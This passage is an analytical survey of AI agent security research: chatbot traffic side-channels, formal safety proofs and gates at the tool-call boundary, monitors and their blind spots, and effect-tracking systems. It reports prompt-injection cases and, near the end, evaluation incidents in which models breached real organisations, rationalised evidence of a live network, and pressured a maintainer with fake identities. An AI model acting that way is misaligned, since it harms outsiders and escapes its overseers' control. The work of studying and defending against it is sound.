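Encryption hides the content of a message, but usually not its length. With the ciphers that websites commonly use, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Chatbots often stream an answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore record a sequence of sizes and times for each answer without decrypting anything.

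McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this sequence reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 language models, varying the spaces to avoid stored answers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and times, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

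They measured each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the classifier finds the target conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100.0%. According to the paper's text, 17 models had scores above 98%, but its results table has only 12 above that figure and another at exactly 98.0%. Classifiers usually did better with sizes alone than with times alone. For the model Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% with sizes and 64.3% with times.

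McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 20% of the conversations on a target topic with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They caution that this is an extrapolation. Even if they had tested on all 11,716 unrelated questions, a classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 10,000 would have had about a 31% chance of making no mistakes. In real traffic with the same mix of topics, that classifier would raise about one false alarm for every target conversation. If it found 20% of the targets, only 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of the conversations it flagged would be on the topic. The experiment shows that topics leak, but not how reliably an observer could pick out rare conversations in practice.

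They tried three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Inserting fake messages didn't slow the stream but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

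The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. All the measurements predate these changes. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service added a field called "obfuscation" containing random text of varying length, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, but it is judging its own product, and classifiers could still improve on the 92.9% score.

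Such defences can work against one attack but not another. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct the text of answers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping tokens have since made that attack ineffective. But McDonald and Bar Or aimed only to infer the topic, and they could still often do so when a provider grouped tokens. Sending fixed-size messages at a fixed rate would give stronger protection, as constant-time code does, but it would slow the answers and use more bandwidth.

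AI agents also produce encrypted traffic when they consult a model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier used packet sizes, directions and times to identify the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still detect tasks from a single agent's traffic. In separate tests with one user and one model, it identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy. These tests used models on the researchers' own servers, so they did not test the protections that commercial providers have added. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples of every kind of task, and would have more difficulty with an unfamiliar one.

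## Safety proofs at the tool-call boundary of AI agents

Programs P and Q each follow a fixed plan, so a proof can go through their steps one by one. An AI agent instead chooses each step based on a language model's output, and nobody knows how to prove what that output will be.

An AI agent's model can't delete a file by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as delete(f1). Software called an agent framework passes each request to a tool for execution and returns the result to the model. Because the framework is a conventional program, engineers can try to prove properties of it instead of the model, using tool calls as the action alphabet.

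An agent's tools determine what a safety proof can refer to. If the tools are copy(f) and delete(f), the rule that a file must be copied before it is deleted can be stated in terms of tool calls. If the only tool runs any command the model generates, every action has the same name, so the rule has to be stated in terms of what each command does.

### A model that may do anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) replaces the language model with a procedure that has no body. The procedure returns a value of type Action, which lists the tool calls that the framework accepts, and the verifier has to allow for every possible value, a technique called havoc. The proof then covers a careless model, a model following instructions hidden in a web page and a model trying to defeat the framework, since all of them can only return Actions.

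For the folder, suppose the framework records which files have a copy. It carries out every copy(f) call the model makes, but carries out delete(f) only if f has a copy. The model has four possible actions, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten actions. The proof covers sequences of every length without enumerating them, because it checks that the framework responds correctly to each kind of action in any state.

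A boundary event records what the framework does in response to an action. If the model asks for delete(f1), copy(f2) and delete(f2), the events are "nothing", "copied f2" and "deleted f2". The safety policy is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state before, the action, the event and the state after. The folder's policy is that if e deletes f, then f has a copy in s. The model can ask for a forbidden deletion without violating this policy, because the framework responds with the event "nothing".

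### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice, as a simple abstract model M and as a more detailed implementation I. Both accept the same actions, and both have some response to every action in every state. Each has its own states, events and policy, written Π_M and Π_I. The proof uses a relation R between the states of M and I, and a relation Q between their events (not to be confused with program Q). It has to establish three conditions:

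- **R1.** The start states are related by R.
- **R2.** Suppose s_M and s_I are related, and I responds to action a with event e_I and moves to s_I′. Then M can respond to the same action with an event related to e_I and move to a state related to s_I′.
- **R3.** For every pair of steps matched in this way, if the step of M satisfies Π_M, then the step of I satisfies Π_I.

The first two conditions are a forward simulation with events attached. The theorem also assumes that M satisfies Π_M at every step, whatever actions it receives. It concludes that I satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

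To prove it, take any run of I. As in any forward simulation, M can match it step by step, here with the same actions. M satisfies Π_M for every sequence of actions, including this one, and R3 carries the result over to I at each step.

R3 also prevents a strange mapping from making a bad program look correct, a trick Lamport warned about. Suppose I responds to copy(f1) by deleting f1, and Q relates this deletion to the abstract event "copied f1". The abstract step satisfies its policy, but the concrete step deletes a file that has no copy, so R3 fails. This protection depends on someone writing Π_I correctly.

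### The verification of PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of connected steps. Their version has four kinds of action. The policy restricts file reads to a given workspace and tool calls to an approved list, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take. They prove the theorem and the three conditions in Dafny, which compiles the verified code to Python.

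Language models wrote the specification and the proof. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, so Moon and Varshney hide the code from the model while it derives the safety property. The result then has to pass three checks before the final verification:

- Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- Verification must fail when the proof's main invariant and the bodies of its lemmas are removed. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
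- Verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file.

This process was run on two example agents, once each with the code hidden and once with it visible. All four runs passed the checks, and Dafny then proved everything it was given to prove, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

One of the four proofs was nevertheless partly vacuous. The second agent retrieves documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template for safety properties had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model could not see the code, it treated each document read as a tool call, and Dafny proved that every document read was on the approved list. When the model could see the code, it correctly distinguished document reads from tool calls and left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved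 list" was then true because that field was always empty, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

The checks missed this because they test a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each field mentioned in a safety rule can contain something. One agent is too few to estimate how often the problem would occur, but this case shows that a valid proof can omit the effect it was meant to control.

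### From the theorem to the deployed system

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model of the framework. A corollary extends it to the running system. If every externally visible effect of that system corresponds to a modelled event, then every such effect satisfies Π_I. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity and assume it without proof.

Effect exclusivity requires that the agent cannot bypass the framework and that the modelled events include everything that happens when a tool runs. A framework whose copy tool writes to the shared store, as program Q does, can meet the first requirement but fail the second. Every copy goes through the framework, but the event "copied f2" omits the deletion of the other team's data. The theorem still holds for this framework, but the corollary doesn't apply.

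The argument as a whole treats the parts of the system as follows:

| Part of the system | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Model, prompts and training | May be anything |
| Abstract policy and refinement | Proved in Dafny |
| Concrete policy Π_I | Trusted to express what people want |
| Relations R and Q | Trusted |
| Code that turns the model's text into Actions | Trusted to produce only valid Actions |
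| Dafny's verifier and compiler | Trusted |
| Effect exclusivity | Assumed |
| Python runtime, operating system, sandbox, hardware | Outside the proof |
| Concurrency, timing and side channels | Outside the proof |

Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compiler preserved the policy. But the test examined the program's own record, so it could not have revealed an effect the program caused without recording it.

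Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, divide the unproved part more finely. In their system, the agent has to attach a proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before it runs the call. The proof concerns a recorded state, such as the amount of free space in the store, and three further conditions connect this record to the world:

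- **Isolation:** the agent acts only through calls that the Airlock runs.
- **Fidelity:** the recorded state remains a valid description of the world.
- **Adequacy:** whenever the record describes the world and satisfies the contract, the world is safe.

Suppose the record shows 5 GB free in the store, and the contract forbids the agent to copy more than that. Isolation fails if the agent can also write to the store through another program. Fidelity fails if the other team adds 4 GB and the record still shows 5 GB free. Adequacy fails if the contract covers only the folder, because the store can then delete somebody's work even though the record is accurate and the contract is satisfied.

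Ciliberto and colleagues allow an agent to keep direct access to a service if the proof's model covers everything any agent could do with that access, so isolation is not strictly necessary. Isolation is also not enough to protect a resource, because other people and services can still change it, as in the example of the other team's 4 GB.

The system also handles missing information cautiously, by requiring the agent's proof to cover every state consistent with what the agent can see. If the contract forbids evictions and the agent can't see how much space is free, it has to prove that copying is safe even when the store is nearly full. It can't prove this, so the Airlock refuses the call. But this protection works only if the contract's state includes free space.

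### What a gate can enforce

Even a perfectly placed gate, a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect, cannot enforce every rule. Ray (2026) works out the limits in *What Can Be Enforced?*. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. It can base its decision on which actions have already taken effect and on the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list.

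A gate is sound if it never lets the completed actions violate the policy. It is transparent if it never interferes with a run that would have complied. Blocking everything is sound but not transparent, and allowing everything is transparent but not sound. Ray proves that a gate can be both for a given policy (that some run satisfies) exactly when:

1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. the gate can decide, from the information it receives, whether any finite sequence of actions is still free of violations.

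If both conditions hold, the gate simply blocks each action that would complete a bad prefix.

For the converse, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run violates it, although every finite beginning of that run can be extended to a complying run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in the violating run, because the action may belong to a complying one. It therefore allows the whole violating run and is not sound. The second condition is also necessary, because a sound and transparent gate can serve as a test for violations. Given a finite sequence, it interferes exactly when the sequence contains a violation.

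Ray's example of an unenforceable policy is the requirement that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have come. A rule that the agent must eventually delete every file it copies has the same form.

"The store never evicts anything" is a safety property, so whether a gate can enforce it depends on the second condition. To determine whether the next copy will fit, a gate needs the file sizes and the store's free space, not just the names copy(f1) and copy(f2). With that information, it allows the 3 GB copy of f1, which leaves 2 GB free, and blocks the 4 GB copy of f2. The copy-before-delete rule then keeps f2 in the folder.

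The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires judging whether a message contains personal data, and a language model doing this will sometimes be wrong. Ray tested such gates on an agent exposed to attacks, using 949 runs for each setting. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

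### When a monitor can prevent an effect

A monitor that recognises every violation may still do so too late. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives four conditions under which a monitor prevents unsafe effects:

1. Every effect passes through a point where software can hold it back.
2. The software checks and completes the effects one at a time, so each check uses the true history.
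3. A monitor that the software always consults, and waits for, rejects every effect that would make the history unsafe.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the effect.

The proof is by induction. The history is safe at the start because nothing has happened. A blocked request leaves it unchanged. If the software releases an effect, the third and fourth conditions imply that the history is still safe with that effect added.

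The second condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the agent asks to copy both files at once, and the store has 5 GB free. The gate compares 3 GB with 5 GB and allows the first copy. Before that copy has used any space, the gate compares 4 GB with 5 GB and allows the second. Each decision is correct given the history available to the gate, but together the copies need 7 GB, so the store evicts 2 GB of the other team's data. The gate could avoid this by reserving the space as part of the check.

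Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from effects. A monitor for the rule "nobody ever requests an unapproved report" correctly marks the rule as permanently broken after one unapproved request, even if the software blocked the report. If the software blocks everything once a rule is broken, the agent can no longer send even approved reports. A monitor meant to prevent harm should check whether the current request is safe given the effects that have actually happened. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't solve the problem, because that would also erase approvals the monitor still needs.

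The third condition requires the monitor to observe enough to determine the correct answer. Ferrando's test for this is the same as the test for an observable property, but it covers only histories that can occur in the deployment. If two of these histories look identical to the monitor, they must have the same correct answer.

In an experiment by Ferrando, an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. Approvals came through one piece of software and reports through another. Six of the eight requests to send a report were unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked those six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the label identifying the incident, the monitor could no longer distinguish an approval for incident A from one for incident B, and it allowed one unsafe report. When the monitor received only the reports, it blocked both safe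 requests. These are small, constructed cases, but they show that missing information can cause a monitor to allow unsafe requests or block safe ones.

### How much rests on the unproved assumption

The case for proofs at the tool-call boundary is that they don't depend on the model's goals or training. Tests cover only the situations the testers tried, and the model may behave differently in others. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers every sequence of actions, so it would still hold for a more capable model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that proofs are useful even when they cover only part of a system, because they remove whole classes of weakness from that part.

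The main objection to these projects is that they prove the easy part and assume, without proof, the hardest part, which is the one that matters. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker cannot bypass or disable the program that checks tool calls. *Agenra* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean to check rules for authorising an agent's actions, leaves hidden effects outside its proofs. *PerMIT* (2026) points out that Lean certifies statements about a model of the software, but not that the model matches the deployed software.

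*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) presents a safety proof for a gate that holds an agent's action until a person has approved it and refuses any action from a cancelled run. A critic might say the proof shows only that a gate enforcing these rules enforces these rules. Khan replies that the work uncovered two real bugs in the gate's record-keeping, which nobody would have found by reading the rules. That is a fair defence, but the proof doesn't establish that every action reaches the gate. Khan accepts this limit and says that engineering has to ensure that every action does.

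If programmers merely agree to send every tool's actions through the gate, a tool they forget will act unchecked, and nobody may notice. If the operating system blocks all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate, a forgotten tool will produce an error the first time it tries to act over the network. Khan implemented this kind of restriction for network connections and a similar one for files and local communication. People still have to trust the operating system and confine every channel that matters.

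Finding every channel is hard even for specialists. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls inside an operating system. A claim that all 123 paths went through the check was later withdrawn, and six that did not were listed. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that a formal description of the world can narrow the gap between model and reality but cannot certify that the gap is closed, because the description is itself a model. It makes an exception for cases where people explicitly limit both what they want and which part of the world counts.

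Moon and Varshney argue that the match between a specification and a running program does not get worse as models improve, because it is a property of ordinary code. This is true of the match itself, and the theorem holds regardless of the model's ability. But a false assumption can do more harm with a stronger model, which may find and use a gap in the match that a weak model may never find.

The approach therefore survives the objection, but a proof has limited value without engineering that keeps the agent from bypassing the framework. An engineer can look for unguarded network connections and close them, whereas nobody can list everything a model might decide to do. The assumption that nothing bypasses the framework can be reasonable for an agent with a few narrow tools on a confined machine, but not for one that can run any command on a machine with open network access.

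Confinement addresses only the first half of effect exclusivity. It stops the agent from reaching the store except through the copy tool, but the store can still delete the other team's data when that tool writes f2. Engineers can rule out this deletion only if they know what the tool actually does.

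## Declared and actual effects of tool calls

When the agent asks to copy f2, the gate sees a request such as "write 4 GB to the agent's part of the shared store". If the store also deletes 2 GB of another team's data, the gate has approved less than what happened. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the condition that rules this out. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that action a requests, as checked by the gate, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that a actually has in state S. Whenever the gate allows a, we need

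Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

Both sides of the condition contain only protected effects, which are those somebody has decided to control. Each effect has a type, such as deleting data, and a resource, such as the shared store. If nobody lists those deletions as protected, they appear on neither side, and Q satisfies the condition.

The effects of a request can depend on the state S. With 5 GB free, copying f2 only writes 4 GB, but with 2 GB free, it also deletes 2 GB. If the tool's maker declares only the write, the declaration is wrong in the second state, and a gate that protects other people's data could let the deletion through. Declaring the deletion too would cover both states, but the gate would then block every copy, including the harmless ones.

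Once the condition holds, the safety argument is short. Let B be the set of effects that the user has permitted, and suppose the gate allows a only if Req(a) ⊆ B. Then

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ B,

so no allowed action has a protected effect outside B. Zhang and Zhang also assume that every protected effect goes through the gate (as effect exclusivity requires) and that the agent can't tamper with the gate. The result covers effects one at a time. If B includes both reading a private file and sending email, the agent can reveal the file's contents without any single effect leaving B.

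### How much of the state the gate needs

The gate receives only a simplified view of S. This is enough as long as the effects predicted from that view never leave out an actual effect. Suppose the view includes only the fact that the store has at least 5 GB free. The store could have 6 GB or 60 GB free, and its existing data could belong to anyone. In every case, copying f2 writes 4 GB and deletes nothing, so the short declaration is accurate. States with the same view form a fibre, and the declaration has to cover the action's effects in every state of the fibre that can arise.

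Zhang and Zhang extend this to sequences of actions, because an agent might combine permitted actions to produce an effect that none of them has alone. In the longer version of their argument, the gate estimates everything the agent could bring about with its current permissions. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, no program can calculate this exactly in every case. The gate may overestimate and so refuse some harmless actions, but it must never underestimate.

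The gate can underestimate a tool call's effects if it isn't notified of a change. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a user lets a coding agent edit source files and run tests at a time when none of its tools can use the network. The agent's framework later reloads its configuration and gains a network service, without notifying the gate. The agent then runs the tests and directs their output to that service. The gate applies its rule correctly, but its view is out of date and the request mentions only a local test run, so it allows the request and the output leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

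The change doesn't have to involve the agent. Suppose the shared store used to reject new data when it was full, and its administrator changes a setting so that it deletes old data instead. The agent, the copy tool and the tool's declaration stay the same, but copy(f2) now also deletes old data when the store is full.

Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission should list the changes under which it remains valid, including changes to the agent's memory, tools and stage of work. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's effects are still within B. But the gate can only suspend a permission if it detects the change. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often gates detect such changes in real systems.

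### Checking a tool's result against its declaration

When nobody can prove the condition in advance, software can check it while the agent works. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) begins with a gate that hides dangerous tools from the agent. Each tool has a contract listing its requirements, effects, risk level and the authorisation it needs. The gate uses the contracts to find the lowest-cost route to the user's goal, and it reveals a dangerous tool only when that tool is the next step on the route and has the required authorisation. Even a model that obeys malicious instructions can't call a hidden tool.

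This protection depends on accurate contracts. In one experiment, falsifying both a tool's needs and its effects always exposed the dangerous tool. Falsifying only its risk level exposed it in a quarter of cases, because the gate never considers a tool that seems irrelevant to the goal, whatever its risk level. Reviewers should therefore check the declared needs and effects most carefully.

Iyer and Babu's ContractGuard adds three checks. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, corrects any field that differs from a trusted copy, and compares each tool's output with the declared effects. Suppose a calendar tool returns a list of meetings and the item "the user has approved the payment". The contract doesn't mention approvals, so ContractGuard discards that item before the gate can act on it.

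The main test used 100 simulated tools and an agent that obeyed every malicious instruction. A simulated attacker tried up to 256 combinations of changes against each of eight dangerous tools. Without the check on outputs, it succeeded against seven. The agent could legitimately get authorisation for the eighth, so reaching it didn't count. With all three checks, the attacker never succeeded. Six real language models showed the same pattern in a smaller test. When the contracts were honest, ContractGuard removed no tools and the agent still completed every task, but the simulation didn't measure how long the checks would take.

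The result is less impressive than it looks. A simulated tool can affect the world only by writing to a shared record, so discarding an undeclared item cancels its effect completely. A real tool, however, may already have sent an email by then. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their check protects later decisions but can't undo such an action, and they recommend a dry run, a sandbox or human confirmation before anything irreversible.

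ContractGuard also depends on the output revealing the undeclared effect. Q's copy tool returns "copied f2", which matches its contract, so ContractGuard would find nothing to discard. The trusted copy of the contract wouldn't help if its author didn't know that the store deletes old data. If an attacker replaced the trusted copy, ContractGuard would change accurate contracts to match the false one.

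### Recording what the operating system does

An independent record of events removes the need to rely on the tool's own output. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a record with eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside an operating system's kernel. It records the agent's exchanges with its language model in unencrypted form, as well as the programs the agent starts, the files those programs open and the network connections they make.

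AgentSight connects the two records using three clues: which program started which, whether an event followed a model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same file name or address appears in both records. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task. AgentSight therefore has no formal Req(a) and relies on the second model to judge what the task called for.

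Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In one, an agent that was building a program followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the other two, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that were delaying each other by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

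AgentSight increased running time by an average of only 2.9% across three coding tasks, each run three times (0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% for the individual tasks). These figures don't include the price of using the second model.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that monitoring the kernel leaves no system action unobserved is true, at best, only of the computer on which AgentSight runs. If the shared store is on another machine, AgentSight records the connection to it but misses the deletion. It would probably miss the deletion on the same machine too, because the store's own software deletes the data, and AgentSight keeps only events from the agent and the programs the agent started. AgentSight also doesn't block anything, so a person reading its report may learn of the harm only afterwards.

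### Holding effects back until the task ends

Some harms appear only when several calls combine. Suppose an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but the message may give away the key. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating the whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that a system applies or cancels together.

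Cordon puts file changes in a temporary copy, which the agent can read and continue to edit, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results contributed to each later one, so it can trace the chat message back to the log even if the secret is worded differently in the summary. It then checks the task as a whole against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a written policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards both. Some actions also need a person's approval.

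Because Cordon examines the changes themselves, it can catch effects that the request didn't mention. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon found the deletions in the temporary copy and cancelled them. Cordon could catch Q in the same way if the shared store were an ordinary folder, the copy command itself deleted the old data, and the policy protected the other team's data.

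Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that led to a harmful effect when the agent ran unprotected. Imitations of existing defences prevented 14 of these effects, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon prevented all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to handle, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other risks. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% in both cases on the other.

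The introduction to the paper reports that Cordon makes tasks 24.6% to 27.9% faster, but this leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, the results for the 45 risky tasks depend on how the approver responds:

| Setting | Mean time per task | Change in time | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, approve all risky actions | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 1.36 million |
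| Cordon, approve some | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 1.45 million |
| Cordon, reject all risky actions | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 1.42 million |

Rejecting risky actions saves time because it ends some tasks early, so the last row doesn't mean that Cordon does the same work faster. In 15 trials with deliberate failures, Cordon undid the file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's work could continue every time.

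Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and have effects it can observe. It blocks unsupported tools or records that their effects are outside its control. It also can't reverse an outward action after releasing it, or predict everything the receiving service will do. If the shared store is a remote service, the request to copy f2 waits in the outbox, passes the check and causes the deletion after Cordon releases it. Holding messages in the outbox isn't always possible, because an agent may need a reply to its first message before it can write the second.

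### Two security tests that affected outsiders

The 15.2% rate of unauthorised actions mentioned earlier came from office tasks with built-in traps. In 2026, two organisations reported that agents in their security tests had acted against real outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the network as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The internet connection was actually live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

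| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained a company's credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter one company's infrastructure | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
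| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The test's description of the world left out the live internet connection and everyone reachable through it. "Attack this computer" harms somebody if the computer is real but not if it is simulated, and the description put both cases in one fibre. This was especially misleading in the Opus 4.7 runs, because the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Mythos 5 entered the systems of a security company that wasn't a target, because the company's automatic scanner had installed the package to check it for malware. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

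Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still calls this assessment preliminary, but the addition seems right. The false description explains why the Opus 4.7 runs began as they did, but not why the model continued after its own written reasoning had identified the system as real.

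Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If a model finds a working connection, it has evidence that the claim is false, but the instruction still applies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer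 to accept it. A maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

Here the testers knew about the connection but expected agents to use it only for downloads. It also let agents contact strangers, and the instructions didn't specifically tell agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

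The tests had no real-time monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic and AISI counted different things. Anthropic found successful intrusions in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found actions outside the test's scope, including failed attempts, in about one in 12. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Both organisations were testing models on cyberattacks without the usual safeguards, so neither figure estimates how often agents cause side effects in ordinary use.

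ContractGuard would probably not have prevented these incidents, since a tool that ran commands or opened connections was behaving as its contract would have specified. AgentSight could have recorded the connections, and Cordon could have held back some of the messages, but only if somebody had also specified which addresses and people were off limits. Anthropic and AISI are adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. Anthropic's new default for cyber tests permits no outside connection except to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. If the network really is closed, an agent can't reach outsiders through it, even when the prompt describes the world incorrectly.

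## Deriving an abstraction from a stated harm

Closing the network protects outsiders, and the agent has no need to reach them. The shared store is harder to protect because the agent is supposed to use it. A specification for the store must keep enough detail to distinguish copy operations that destroy somebody's data from those that don't. Engineers can work out which details to keep once somebody has stated the harm, which here is that the other team loses data.

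### Harmful states must not look safe

The simplest requirement is that the harm, like any observable property, holds in all of a fibre's states or in none of them. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call an abstraction function appropriate for a specification if every basic statement in the specification, such as "the other team has lost data", has the same truth value in any two states the function merges.

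A weaker requirement is often enough. The abstraction may merge harmful and harmless states, provided that the merged state counts as harmful. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this rule to checking controllers that learned by trial and error. An abstract state counts as a failure if even one of its concrete states is a failure, so the abstraction can raise false alarms but can't hide a harm. For example, suppose α records only whether any data have disappeared from the store. It merges the other team's data loss with a routine clean-up in which the agent removes its own copy. Both count as harmful, so the team gets some unnecessary warnings but doesn't miss any losses.

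Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, build a one-sided abstraction while an agent explores. They draw boxes in the state space so that every unsafe state the agent has visited lies inside a box. Some safe states end up inside too, and the user sets a limit on their share. A lower limit may require more boxes.

The guarantee covers only unsafe states that the agent has already visited, and the whole space counts as safe at the start. In preliminary experiments, the method reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning algorithms. The method is useful in a simulator, but on the shared store, somebody would have to lose data before the abstraction recorded the danger.

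### Every possible outcome must appear

The abstract model must also have a step for every concrete step. If an action can take the concrete system from s to s′, the same action must be able to take the abstract model from α(s) to α(s′). Every concrete run then has an abstract counterpart, so if no abstract run reaches a state marked as harmful, no concrete run does either. Clarke and colleagues use the corresponding result for a broad class of specifications about every run.

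Suppose the agent has already copied f1, and α keeps only whether the store has any free space. Copying f2 destroys data if 2 GB are free, but not if 6 GB are free. The abstract action must therefore include both outcomes. An engineer who tried the copy once, on a nearly empty store, might include only the harmless outcome and prove the agent safe in the model, even though it can destroy data in the real store.

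Including every outcome can produce false alarms. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If α merges green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The abstract light can then stay at "go" forever, so a model checker, which explores every state of a model, wrongly reports that the light may never return to red.

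When the model includes probabilities, the same approach gives an upper bound on the risk. Bacci and Parker allow for faults such as an action that sometimes runs twice. Suppose copy(f1) does this with probability 0.1 and leaves two separate copies, which take 6 GB. If α merges all states with 4 to under 7 GB free, the abstract model gives a 0.1 probability of loss. This is correct with 5 GB free but too high with 6.5 GB free, where both copies fit. Bacci and Parker assume that they know how the environment responds to each action. If the model of the store omitted its deletions, the bound would be 0 however little space was free.

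### States grouped together must behave alike

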